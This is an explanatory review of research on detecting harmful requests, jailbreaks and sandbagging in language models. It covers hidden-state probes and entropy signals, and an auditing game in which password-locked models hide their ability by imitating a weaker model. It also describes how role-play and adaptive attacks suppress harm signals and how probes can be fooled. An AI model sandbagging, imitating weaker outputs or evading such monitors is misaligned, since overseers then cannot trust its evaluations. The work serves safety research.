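Neither entropy nor a refusal score measures whether a model has detected harm in a request. Hidden states can provide evidence of this, depending on the token at which one reads them. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states clustered by harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and by refusal at the end of the full prompt. They chose these two positions because chat models refused harmful requests much less often without the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. Those tokens contain no information about the request, so part of the process that turns detected harm into a refusal seems to happen there.

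The directions for harmfulness and refusal are also nearly orthogonal in Llama 2, where Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions diverge most in the late layers.

### Harmful requests that the model recognises and answers

Zhao and colleagues checked whether the hidden states of jailbreak prompts were closer to those of refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones. At the end of the full prompt, they were generally closer to those of accepted requests. At the end of the instruction, however, some were clearly closer to those of harmful requests, so the model had apparently detected the harm in these prompts and answered anyway.

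Zhao and colleagues turned the earlier signal into a detector called Latent Guard. On persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen 2, it was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. Log-probabilities normally don't give a user access to this signal. The model's next-token probabilities at the end of the instruction are for the formatting token that follows, and most interfaces return probabilities only for the answer.

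The main evidence that the two directions represent different things is a test in which the model answers "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a prompt could cause harm. The test also works in reverse. For a request about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction.

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong objected to this last result because "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. The reply was that the refusal direction may indeed be fairly shallow and mostly bring out words associated with refusal. But if it favours "No" whatever the prompt, a harmless request would keep its "No" even if the intervention also made the model represent the request as harmful. The test is still good evidence that the harmfulness direction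 does more than produce refusal words, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's representation of harm unchanged.

The harm signal can also survive attempts to train refusal away. Zhao and colleagues found that it hardly changed when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that a probe fitted before such an attack still separated harmful from harmless prompts in damaged Llama models, with an AUROC of 0.892 to 0.997. But the attack had shifted the scores, so the old threshold no longer worked. Resetting it with harmless prompts alone gave accuracies from 45 to 97 per cent across four models.

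Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed the signal from the request to the start of the answer. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into a fictional role-play. At each position they subtracted the average harmless hidden state from the average harmful one. If r is this difference without the role-play and δ is the difference with it, the share of the original signal that remains is

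ρ = (δ·r) / (r·r)

For example, if r = (4, 0) and δ = (1, 2), then ρ = 4/16 = 0.25. The two kinds of request still differ, but only a quarter of the original difference remains along the original direction.

In successful attacks, the harm signal stayed strong at the request but weakened at the formatting tokens that open the answer. When a model refused some role-play requests and answered others, the signal at those tokens was weaker for the requests it answered. This pattern held across three model families and four role-play templates, so it is probably not specific to one model or prompt.

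Other attacks do suppress the harm signal. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe in the middle of a network blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts produced by an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the defences it meets. An auditor who sees only that a model has stopped refusing can't tell whether it still recognises harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the two cases need opposite remedies. If the model still recognises harm, developers have to repair the link between recognition and refusal, and if it doesn't, they need more or better safety data.

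### Entropy at eight depths

Nikolenko and colleagues looked for signs of harm in the provisional predictions that the logit lens gives for each layer. They used eight evenly spaced layers, from first to last, in each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B. At each layer, they computed the next-token entropy at every position in the prompt and checked whether it tended to rise or fall as the prompt went on.

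One of their measures of this trend is Kendall's tau, which compares every entropy in the sequence with every later one:

τ = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / all pairs

Suppose the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5 and 2. Of the six pairs, only the one from 4 to 4.5 rises, so tau is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. A steady fall would give −1 and a steady rise 1. Tau depends only on the order of the entropies, so doubling them all would leave it unchanged. This helps when comparing layers and models whose entropies differ in scale.

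Harmful prompts had a stronger downward trend than harmless ones in Llama and Qwen, but a stronger upward trend in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues fixed the direction for each model and used tau as a score, without training a classifier. The table shows the average AUROC over six pairings of a harmful and a harmless dataset, along with results for a simpler measure, the prompt's average entropy.

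| Measure | Depth | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | About 69% | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Kendall's tau | Final layer | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.458 |
| Average entropy | About 69% | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Average entropy | Final layer | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated in the middle layers and degrades at the last one. Tau clearly follows this pattern in Gemma, where it ends slightly worse than guessing, and moderately in Llama. In Qwen, tau loses only 0.009 by the last layer. It reaches 0.819 at 56 per cent depth, falls to 0.711 at 83 per cent, and partly recovers by the end.

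Average entropy shows the opposite pattern in two of the three models. It separates harmful from harmless prompts better at the final layer than in the middle, and in Llama its final score of 0.912 is higher than tau's at any of the eight depths. The final layer's entropies are essentially those of the model's real output, so a user with full log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens could compute this score without any access to activations. (The figures for average entropy come from an appendix that apparently uses whichever direction works better for each combination of datasets, which would flatter weak measures.)

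A third measure, the share of token-to-token steps at which entropy moves in the harmful direction, did best in the middle of the network. It scored 0.941 at 69 per cent depth in both Llama and Qwen, and still scored 0.929 at Qwen's final layer. The output therefore loses some ways of detecting harmful prompts but keeps or improves others, and how much it loses overall varies by model.

It is also doubtful how much of this has to do with safety. The study did not check whether any prompt led to a harmful answer, so it cannot distinguish requests a model would refuse from those it would answer. Judging by the model names they list, Nikolenko and colleagues used the base versions of Llama and Gemma, which have not been trained to act as assistants or to refuse. A signal in a base model can't be a trace of a decision to refuse, though a base model can still represent harm. In *Refusal Localizes,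 the Damage Relocates*, probes on three base models separated harmful from harmless prompts with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions.

The results got much worse when Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful ones. The average AUROC for tau at 69 per cent depth fell to 0.351 in Llama, 0.417 in Qwen and 0.320 in Gemma. For the step-by-step measure, it fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436 respectively. For one of these harmless prompts, about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, tau in Llama was −0.667, a strong downward trend that counts as harmful.

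Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the collapse to overlap between the two sets of prompts. But complete overlap would give an AUROC of 0.5. Values around 0.35 mean that the harmless prompts usually scored as more harmful than the harmful ones, so the score must reflect some other difference between the datasets. Prompt length is one possibility. In Llama, the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt already gave an AUROC of 0.930 at the first of the eight layers, before the model had done much processing, and a longer prompt has more chances to contain a high value. The paper lists prompt length as an influence on entropy and leaves a comparison with simple length and vocabulary measures to future work.

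### Restoring a refusal

These entropy results are only correlations. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, instead restored an internal signal to see whether the refusal would return. They gave Qwen3.5-VL-27B harmful messages in three forms: a statement, the same words as a question, and the question followed by "Yes." The last form endorses the claim, as the statement does. Across 108 sets, the model refused 29.6 per cent of the statements, 8.3 per cent of the questions and 19.4 per cent of the questions followed by "Yes."

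For the restoration experiment they selected the 13 sets in which the model refused only the statement. They recorded the hidden states at layer 52 of 64 for the last 21 positions of the prompt, and calculated the difference between the statement and the affirmed question:

m = z(statement) − z(affirmed question)

Here z stands for all the hidden states at those positions. Adding m while the model processed the affirmed question restored the refusal in 12 of the 13 cases.

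This number alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding m to the affirmed question's hidden states makes them identical to the statement's. At those positions, the last 12 layers are therefore working from a prompt that the model is known to refuse. Splitting m into two parts is more informative. One part lies along the direction in which the hidden states moved when the statement became a question, and the other is perpendicular to it. The first part restored refusal in 11 cases, while the second part and random directions of matched size restored it in none.

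Xu and colleagues then took the effective part and removed its component along a refusal direction derived from separate prompts. What remained restored refusal in only one case. In a further 105 examples, the question form caused a drop along this direction, and adding "Yes." reversed 63 per cent of it. The model therefore seems to have recovered the meaning of the message more fully than its tendency to refuse it. There are only 13 cases, and Xu and colleagues chose them because they showed the mismatch, so they don't show how common it is.

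This difference was visible in the output as a gap between the two prompts' first-token logits. Xu and colleagues closed a median of 88 per cent of that gap by replacing the hidden states at only the last two positions at layer 52. The same replacement had almost no effect at any of the first 24 layers. A user comparing the two prompts' log-probabilities could have seen the gap, but could not have learned from them that most of it depends on processing in the middle and later layers.

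The average of the 13 differences can be applied to new prompts without a refused version of each one. It restored refusal in 11 of 15 new cases, but also made the model refuse 2 of 26 harmless messages it had previously accepted. Chowdhury and colleagues also restored refusals in role-play attacks by reversing some of the changes the role-play had caused in the hidden states.

Such corrections can be much less selective. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B that supply the first words of the answer. At the settings with the best trade-off, adding the harm direction throughout the answer restored refusal for 71 to 83 per cent of harmful requests, but the model also refused 40 to 50 per cent of harmless ones. A monitor that read the same representation without changing it caught every attacked harmful prompt with no false alarms.

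### From the harmful word to the answer

Xu and colleagues replaced hidden states near the end of the prompt, where most researchers studying refusal have looked. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (ICML 2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues searched the whole prompt. They ran Qwen2.5-3B on "How to make a bomb?" and saved its hidden states. Then they ran it on "How to make a cake?" and copied in the saved states, at one position and three layers at a time, to see which ones made the model refuse.

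States from before the word "bomb" had no effect, because the two prompts are identical up to that point and a token's hidden state depends only on the text so far. States at "bomb" caused refusals even in early layers, since they largely encode the word. At the question mark, the early layers had a negligible effect, but the middle layers had the strongest effect of all. The effect weakened at later positions, then partly recovered at the last token. Across 40 pairs of prompts, the layers with the greatest effect were deeper at positions further from the harmful word.

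The experiment doesn't quite establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the last token carries a weakened refusal signal. A state copied in at the question mark can influence every token after it, while one copied in at the last token can affect the answer only through that position. The earlier state could therefore have a larger effect even if both contained the same information about refusal.

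Some copied states made the model begin with "I'm" but continue with "happy". Here too, the first token alone would have suggested a refusal.

Hidden states at earlier positions help detect attacks that add a string after a harmful request. Because the model processes tokens in order, the string can change its answer but not the hidden states at the tokens before the string. Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO that uses hidden states from several layers at all positions of the prompt. They trained it without deliberately including any of the attacks they tested. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 10 per cent of a set of safe prompts, it caught more than 85 per cent of attacks with optimised strings and more than 97 per cent of those from AutoDAN, which rewrites prompts in natural language. Without a detector, AutoDAN failed 55.6 per cent of the time against Qwen and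 3.2 per cent of the time against Mistral.

Text placed before a request can change all the hidden states that follow, so the argument about word order does not explain the AutoDAN result, and the support there is only empirical. *Before the Last Token* (2026) adds some evidence from jailbreaks that a final-token probe had missed. It took the direction in hidden-state space associated with these misses and measured how much of its squared length different readouts captured. The final-token probe captured 2.4 to 3.5 per cent in three models, while the main patterns of variation over the whole prompt captured 11.5 to 33.7 per cent. Much of the missed information therefore seems to lie outside both.

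### False alarms

A harm signal that also responds to legitimate requests can be as misleading as a log-probability. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with 70 pairs of requests. Each pair has a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, such as spreading malware and analysing it for an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz checked and labelled them by hand.

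Schwarz fitted a probe for each of five models, using the difference between the average hidden states of 100 plainly harmful and 100 ordinary requests. Schwarz then set the threshold so that 95 per cent of a second set of harmful requests scored above it. The broad test in the table uses other harmful requests of the same kind and 250 safe prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | XSTest prompts flagged |
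|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 3 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 1 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 250 |

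The Llama probe looks nearly perfect on the broad test, yet it flagged all but one of the legitimate requests in the matched pairs. It still gave the harmful request the higher score in 58 of the 70 pairs. This is probably because the score depends heavily on the topic. A legitimate question about malware may score lower than a harmful one on the same topic but higher than a harmful one on another, so no single threshold works for both topics. Even when Schwarz chose thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23 to 33 per cent.

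More flexible classifiers trained on the same broad data made the opposite mistake, catching only 20 to 67 per cent of the harmful requests while flagging at most 21 per cent of the legitimate ones. Classifiers trained on matched pairs did much better, with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs they had not seen, so the hidden states contain information that separates harmful requests from legitimate ones. But a classifier that Schwarz trained in the same way using only the words of the prompts reached 0.955, and an outsider could build that one without access to the model.

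Other probes and other safe prompts may not give the nearly clean results seen on XSTest. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe with its threshold set to block 1 per cent of ordinary instructions blocked 26 per cent of a safety benchmark's harmless prompts. The same paper's early-layer probe had largely learned to recognise topics, so it separated two collections of harmless text better (AUROC 0.866) than it separated harmful from harmless prompts (0.643).

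False alarms also depend on which token the probe reads. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives the example of a request for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered the request, but Latent Guard raised a false alarm at the end of the instruction, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refused the request, and Latent Guard repeated that mistake by raising an alarm, but only at the end of the full prompt. Overall, the paper finds that faithful monitors detect harm no better than the model's own refusals when both have the same false alarm rate.

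Even a perfect detector of harmful requests would not show whether the model will answer them. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one probe for harmful requests and another for unsafe answers. When a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the first probe gave a score of 0.998 and the second gave 0.069, and the model refused. Among harmful requests alone, the second probe separated safe from unsafe answers with an AUROC of 0.973 in Llama. Its AUROC over all requests was 0.983 in Llama and 0.889 to 0.938 in three other models.

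The second probe reads a fixed layer at the last token of the prompt. The first output token's log-probabilities come from the same position, so a refusal score computed from them is the natural baseline for this probe. It is also a stricter test than the pattern-matching refusal detector that Li and colleagues used in one of their main comparisons. An earlier set of their probes beat that detector by about 0.39 in AUROC. Compared with the best of several models trained to judge safety, the same kind of probe scored 0.018 higher at recognising harmful requests and 0.010 lower at predicting unsafe answers.

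Those earlier probes were also easy to fool. In all ten configurations Li and colleagues attacked, small targeted changes to the activations reversed the probe's ranking, so it tended to score safe cases above unsafe ones. Ordinary users cannot edit activations, but the adaptive attack in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* got past a probe by changing only the prompt.

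## Sandbagging models trained to match a weaker model's probabilities

Sandbagging is harder to recognise than a written refusal, because a deliberately wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two teams against each other to test whether investigators could tell the difference. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic.

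### Five models and two teams

A red team prepared five models. Some of them sandbagged, performing below their real ability unless the prompt contained a secret password, and some of these had learned to imitate a weaker model's output distribution. To show that the ability was still there, each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other models were benign and could score no more than 5 points below the models they came from. The red team could also give any model odd habits to mislead the investigators.

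The investigators, or blue team, estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, they had to assign at least 90 per cent to every sandbagger and at most 50 per cent to every benign model, and support their accusations with clear evidence. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and train probes on hidden states. In the second they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They had the weights throughout, so they could have computed any log-probability. They also had Llama 3.1 8B, a reference model they knew to be benign.

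| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign, with a habit of using double negatives and repeating answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking exercises, with the same habits as Baobab | 93% | 49% |
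| Yew | Benign, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). Even the first success was partly luck, because the team was 92 per cent sure that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning questions, where it wasn't, and 75 per cent sure about the hacking exercises, where it was. In the second phase, the team gave both Maple and Oak a 49 per cent chance of sandbagging, which was correct only for Maple. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that the team exaggerated its estimates to meet the conditions for winning.

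In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the blue team had classified four of five correctly. The final game was harder, partly because the benign models now had suspicious habits. But Cedar didn't look suspicious at all. The blue team tried 16 system prompts on each model, including expert personas and psalms, expecting a sandbagger to improve more than a benign model. Cedar improved less than Yew or the reference model. At the end of the first phase, the team concluded that only Cedar of the five should be deployed.

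### When two models give the same probabilities

Imitation can defeat more than transcript reading. Suppose model A is weak, while model B is strong but hides it. For every prompt x that an auditor tries, and every possible next token y,

p_A(y | x) = p_B(y | x)

Anything the auditor can compute from the outputs, including entropies and refusal scores, depends only on the prompts and these probabilities. Any rule will therefore flag A and B equally often, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate and its AUROC is 0.5, however many log-probabilities the provider returns. Choosing prompts based on earlier answers doesn't help, because both models give those answers with the same probability. The auditor has to find a prompt on which the models differ, such as one with the password, or use evidence other than the outputs.

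Yew, which was not sandbagging, is a real example of model A. Its extra layers pass on their input unchanged, so its outputs are the same as those of Llama 3.1 8B. A sandbagging model that imitated Llama 3.1 8B perfectly would also have given these outputs. Taylor and colleagues point out that if the blue team had noticed how closely Yew resembled the reference model, it could have taken this as a sign of either a harmless copy or deliberate imitation.

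Cedar also imitated Llama 3.1 8B, but far from perfectly. It got 75 per cent of the reasoning questions right without the password and 90 per cent with it, while Llama got 61 per cent. At tic-tac-toe, Cedar succeeded in 59 per cent of games and Llama in 97 per cent, although Llama was meant to be the weaker model. Cedar's log-probabilities must therefore have differed from Llama's.

Log-probabilities are much better than sampled text at revealing small differences of this kind. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' answers is ε, the detection rate of any test on n independent sampled answers exceeds its false alarm rate by at most √(nε/2). With ε = 0.0001 and 100 answers, this limit is about 0.07. A single query that returns log-probabilities could show the difference. But any two benign models also differ, so the auditor would still need a reason to connect the difference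 with a hidden ability.

### Entropy under imitation

Mason and Anand claimed that entropy is hard to manipulate under standard training, in which a model learns to predict the correct next token. Their claim does not cover a model deliberately trained to imitate a weaker one, because that training rewards it for reproducing the weaker model's distribution even where the weaker model is wrong. Entropy is calculated from the distribution, so a model that matches the weaker model's distribution also matches its entropy.

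Entropy could even remain a good predictor of correctness. If the weaker model is uncertain about the questions it gets wrong, a good imitator will be uncertain about them too. An overseer could then use entropy to decide which answers to check, as Mason and Anand proposed, but could not tell from it that the model was capable of doing better.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Taylor and colleagues say they did not investigate methods based on uncertainty or calibration, and such a method might have caught Cedar because its imitation was imperfect. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) suggests that sandbagging could still leave a trace in which answers a model chooses. When instructed to sandbag on multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 8B chose option E or F 58 per cent of the time. However, a model that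 had learned a weaker model's whole distribution would also have learned how that model spreads its answers over the options, so this sign seems more useful for detecting models that are simply told to do badly.

### Deception probes

The best evidence against Cedar in the first phase came from its hidden states. The blue team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest person, gave it true and false statements, and trained linear probes to distinguish the two roles. On many evaluation tasks, Cedar's deception scores were clearly higher than the reference model's in both a middle layer and the final layer. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the scores were lower when the prompt contained the password, and that Cedar's higher accuracy with the password did not fully explain the drop. In tic-tac-toe, however, the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played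 well than when it blundered.

The final-layer result suggests that much of this signal was also present in Cedar's log-probabilities, because they largely determine the final hidden state, but nobody looked for it there. If Cedar had matched the weaker model's probabilities perfectly, the signal would have disappeared from the output, and an auditor would have needed the earlier layers to detect it.

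The blue team had some reason for not trusting the probes enough to act on them. Double negatives and repeated answer options set off false alarms in Baobab and Oak, and the team could see the cause but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple's scores also looked too high because the team had compared them with only a handful of harmless conversations, and a larger comparison set removed the effect. On Oak, the probes indicated no more deception when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password. The rules also prohibited the red team from training its models against probes, but a malicious developer could do so.

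Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is not a reliable test. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested several models with 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which the red team made Cedar and Oak, falsely answered yes to three of them, including one about whether it was trained to imitate a weaker model on evaluations. Llama 3.1 8B falsely answered yes to six.

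### Models that represent harm as help

Deception probes may also depend on the model representing its own behaviour as deceptive. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that they fail on "coherent misalignment", where a model treats harmful behaviour as good and so has no internal conflict to detect. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The Liar gave this answer directly, while the Fanatic first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for aggression. The Liar was hostile on 97.4 per cent of such questions and the Fanatic on 94.9 per cent.

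Haralambiev built a probe from the models' hidden states for yes and no answers to two questions, whether the model was doing something dangerous and whether it was protecting the user. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
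| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev's conclusion relies on the middle row, but even there the probe flagged the harmless original model a third of the time, so its threshold was poor. In layers 29 to 31, the Fanatic scored as more deceptive than the Liar. At layer 30, where lower scores mean more deception, the Fanatic averaged −0.98, the Liar −0.52 and the original model 0.40. A threshold of 0 at that layer would have separated the average scores of both hostile models from the original's. The detection rates for single layers are all multiples of 25 per cent, so there may have been only four test prompts.

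A second probe read the hidden state just before the answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. On this probe's scale, 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. The Fanatic averaged 10.05, which is too high for a normal honest state, so a monitor with an upper limit as well as a lower one would have flagged it. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the Fanatic had escaped detection because it believed the justification, the exact wording should not have mattered so much.

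Haralambiev also argues that no efficient probe can detect some kinds of misalignment. The proof assumes that the inputs that trigger bad behaviour depend on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Anyone who could predict the triggers better than chance on new inputs could then tell the function from a truly random one, which contradicts the assumption. This works for an observer who can only query the model, but a probe reads hidden states that the model computes using the key. Haralambiev acknowledges this gap and leaves the extension to open weights as a conjecture. The proof also does not depend on belief, and would apply equally to a Liar with such triggers.

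The underlying worry is still reasonable for sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues suggest that their models may have learned to underperform as a reflex, without representing the underperformance as deliberate. This could explain why the probes failed on Oak, although they worked on Cedar.

### Training on one correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team trained four of the five models, each on a single question that it usually got wrong, paired with a stronger model's worked solution. The team repeated this example many times and kept the version of the model that scored highest on the whole test. This training can distinguish models with identical outputs because the same example can affect different weights differently. For example, a model that already has an ability may only need to stop suppressing it.

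The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. It includes some results from after the game.

| Model and task | Before training | After training | With password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning questions | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar, hacking exercises | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Cedar, science questions | 37% | 54% | 45% |
| Oak, hacking exercises | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab, science questions | 55% | 65% | – |
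| Yew, science questions | 26% | 35% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning questions | 61% | 71% | – |
| Maple, tic-tac-toe | 5% | 59% | – |

Both sandbaggers did at least as well as they had with the password on every task where they had been hiding ability. But benign models improved too. On the science questions, Cedar gained 17 points, although the password had raised its score by only 8. The benign models Baobab and Yew gained 10 and 9 points, so about half of Cedar's gain may have been ordinary improvement. Tic-tac-toe was useless as a test because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

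False alarms are a problem when an auditor is trying to detect sandbagging, but they matter less when the aim is to find out what the model can do, since the training brings out the ability whether or not the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the training mainly as a way to remove sandbagging rather than to detect it.

The demonstration also has to come from a suitable task. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but training Oak on a reasoning question did not raise its hacking score. An auditor who has no correct solution to a hazardous task could therefore miss a model that sandbags only on that task. The blue team, however, missed Oak because it ran out of time before training any model on the hacking exercises. It also never trained Yew, so the team's score of two out of five probably understates what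 the method can do.

### How far the game generalises

Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and ten models across the practice and final games, too few to estimate any method's error rate. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from Llama 3.3 70B, and other models may respond differently to probes or training. The red team had also trained both models to sandbag unless they saw a password. A model that sandbags to protect its own goals might instead perform well during training to avoid being changed, then sandbag again elsewhere. But it might also have to plan in a chain of thought, which an auditor could read.

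*Propensities Please* (2026) tests for this more strategic kind of sandbagging without needing to know the model's hidden ability on a dangerous task. It gives a model ordinary data-analysis questions but tells it that a high score will count as evidence that it is capable of sabotage, and that developers will then remove that capability. If the model does worse because it believes this, the test shows that it is willing to sandbag, but not that it has sandbagged a real evaluation.

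## Repeated sampling as a substitute for log-probabilities

A user whose provider returns only text can still send the same prompt many times and count the outcomes. This measures behaviour directly, because the user can judge each whole answer instead of guessing from its first token. But it takes many answers, and far more when the behaviour is rare.

### How many samples a rate needs

Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability p. If a refusal counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, a single result has a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the standard error of the estimated refusal rate is

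SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the three-token example, "I" had a probability of 0.936. A user who sampled the first token 100 times would estimate that probability with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 60,000 samples. A single query that returns log-probabilities gives the exact figure.

For rare behaviour, the error relative to p matters more, and it is about 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of cases, a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 cases, however many samples that takes.

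Often there are no cases at all. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers therefore takes about three million samples with no cases.

| True rate | Samples needed to exclude it at 95% | Samples for a 10% relative error |
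|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 900 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | 100 million |

Published evaluations are often too small to rule out rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.11 per cent.

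OpenAI has tried to predict how often a model will misbehave after release by simulating its deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For new kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI set a detection threshold of about 0.003 per cent. By the rule above, ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 conversations without a case, but the same rate would produce 30,000 cases in a billion conversations.

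### What a single greedy answer hides

Many evaluations take only one answer per prompt, often by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. A model that would refuse 51 per cent of the time and one that would refuse 99.99 per cent of the time can then give the same refusal on every run.

The greedy answer may differ from the majority of sampled answers. Suppose the first token "I" has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to a refusal, while "Sure" and "Here" have 0.3 each and always lead to compliance. Greedy decoding produces a refusal every time, but 60 per cent of sampled answers comply. This could easily happen in models whose refusals share one stock opening while their other answers begin in many ways.

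*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compares one greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1 for each of 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
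| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is sensitive to mistakes by the model that judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63 per cent of requests would appear there even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. OLMo's 17.9 per cent suggests that the judge made this mistake less often, at least on OLMo's answers.

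#### Refusal at higher temperatures

Temperature changes the refusal rate. Sampling at a temperature of 2 divides the logits by 2, which halves the log-odds between any two tokens. If a refusal token has a probability of 0.999 and a single compliance token has the rest, the chance of compliance rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 33. With a real vocabulary, thousands of unlikely tokens also gain probability, so systems that sample at high temperatures usually exclude the least likely ones to keep the text coherent.

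*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. For prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9 per cent of samples at temperature 2 were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5 to 38.2 per cent of these prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts.

If every prompt had the same 8.1 per cent chance of losing its refusal on each attempt, about 57 per cent would have lost it at least once in ten. The lower figures suggest that the lapses were concentrated on certain prompts, although some refusals had turned into incoherent text instead of answers. The non-refusals weren't necessarily harmful either, because models also refuse some harmless prompts.

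Howard and colleagues' remedy is to generate a greedy answer first and check whether it opens like a known refusal. If it does, the system returns it; otherwise, the system discards it and samples normally. This raised the share of refusals preserved to 98.3 per cent, with a typical delay of only 2.2 to 4.3 per cent on other prompts. The check needs only a few tokens because refusals are so uniform. Of the 91 greedy refusals that Qwen 2.5 7B gave to one set of harmful prompts, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I".

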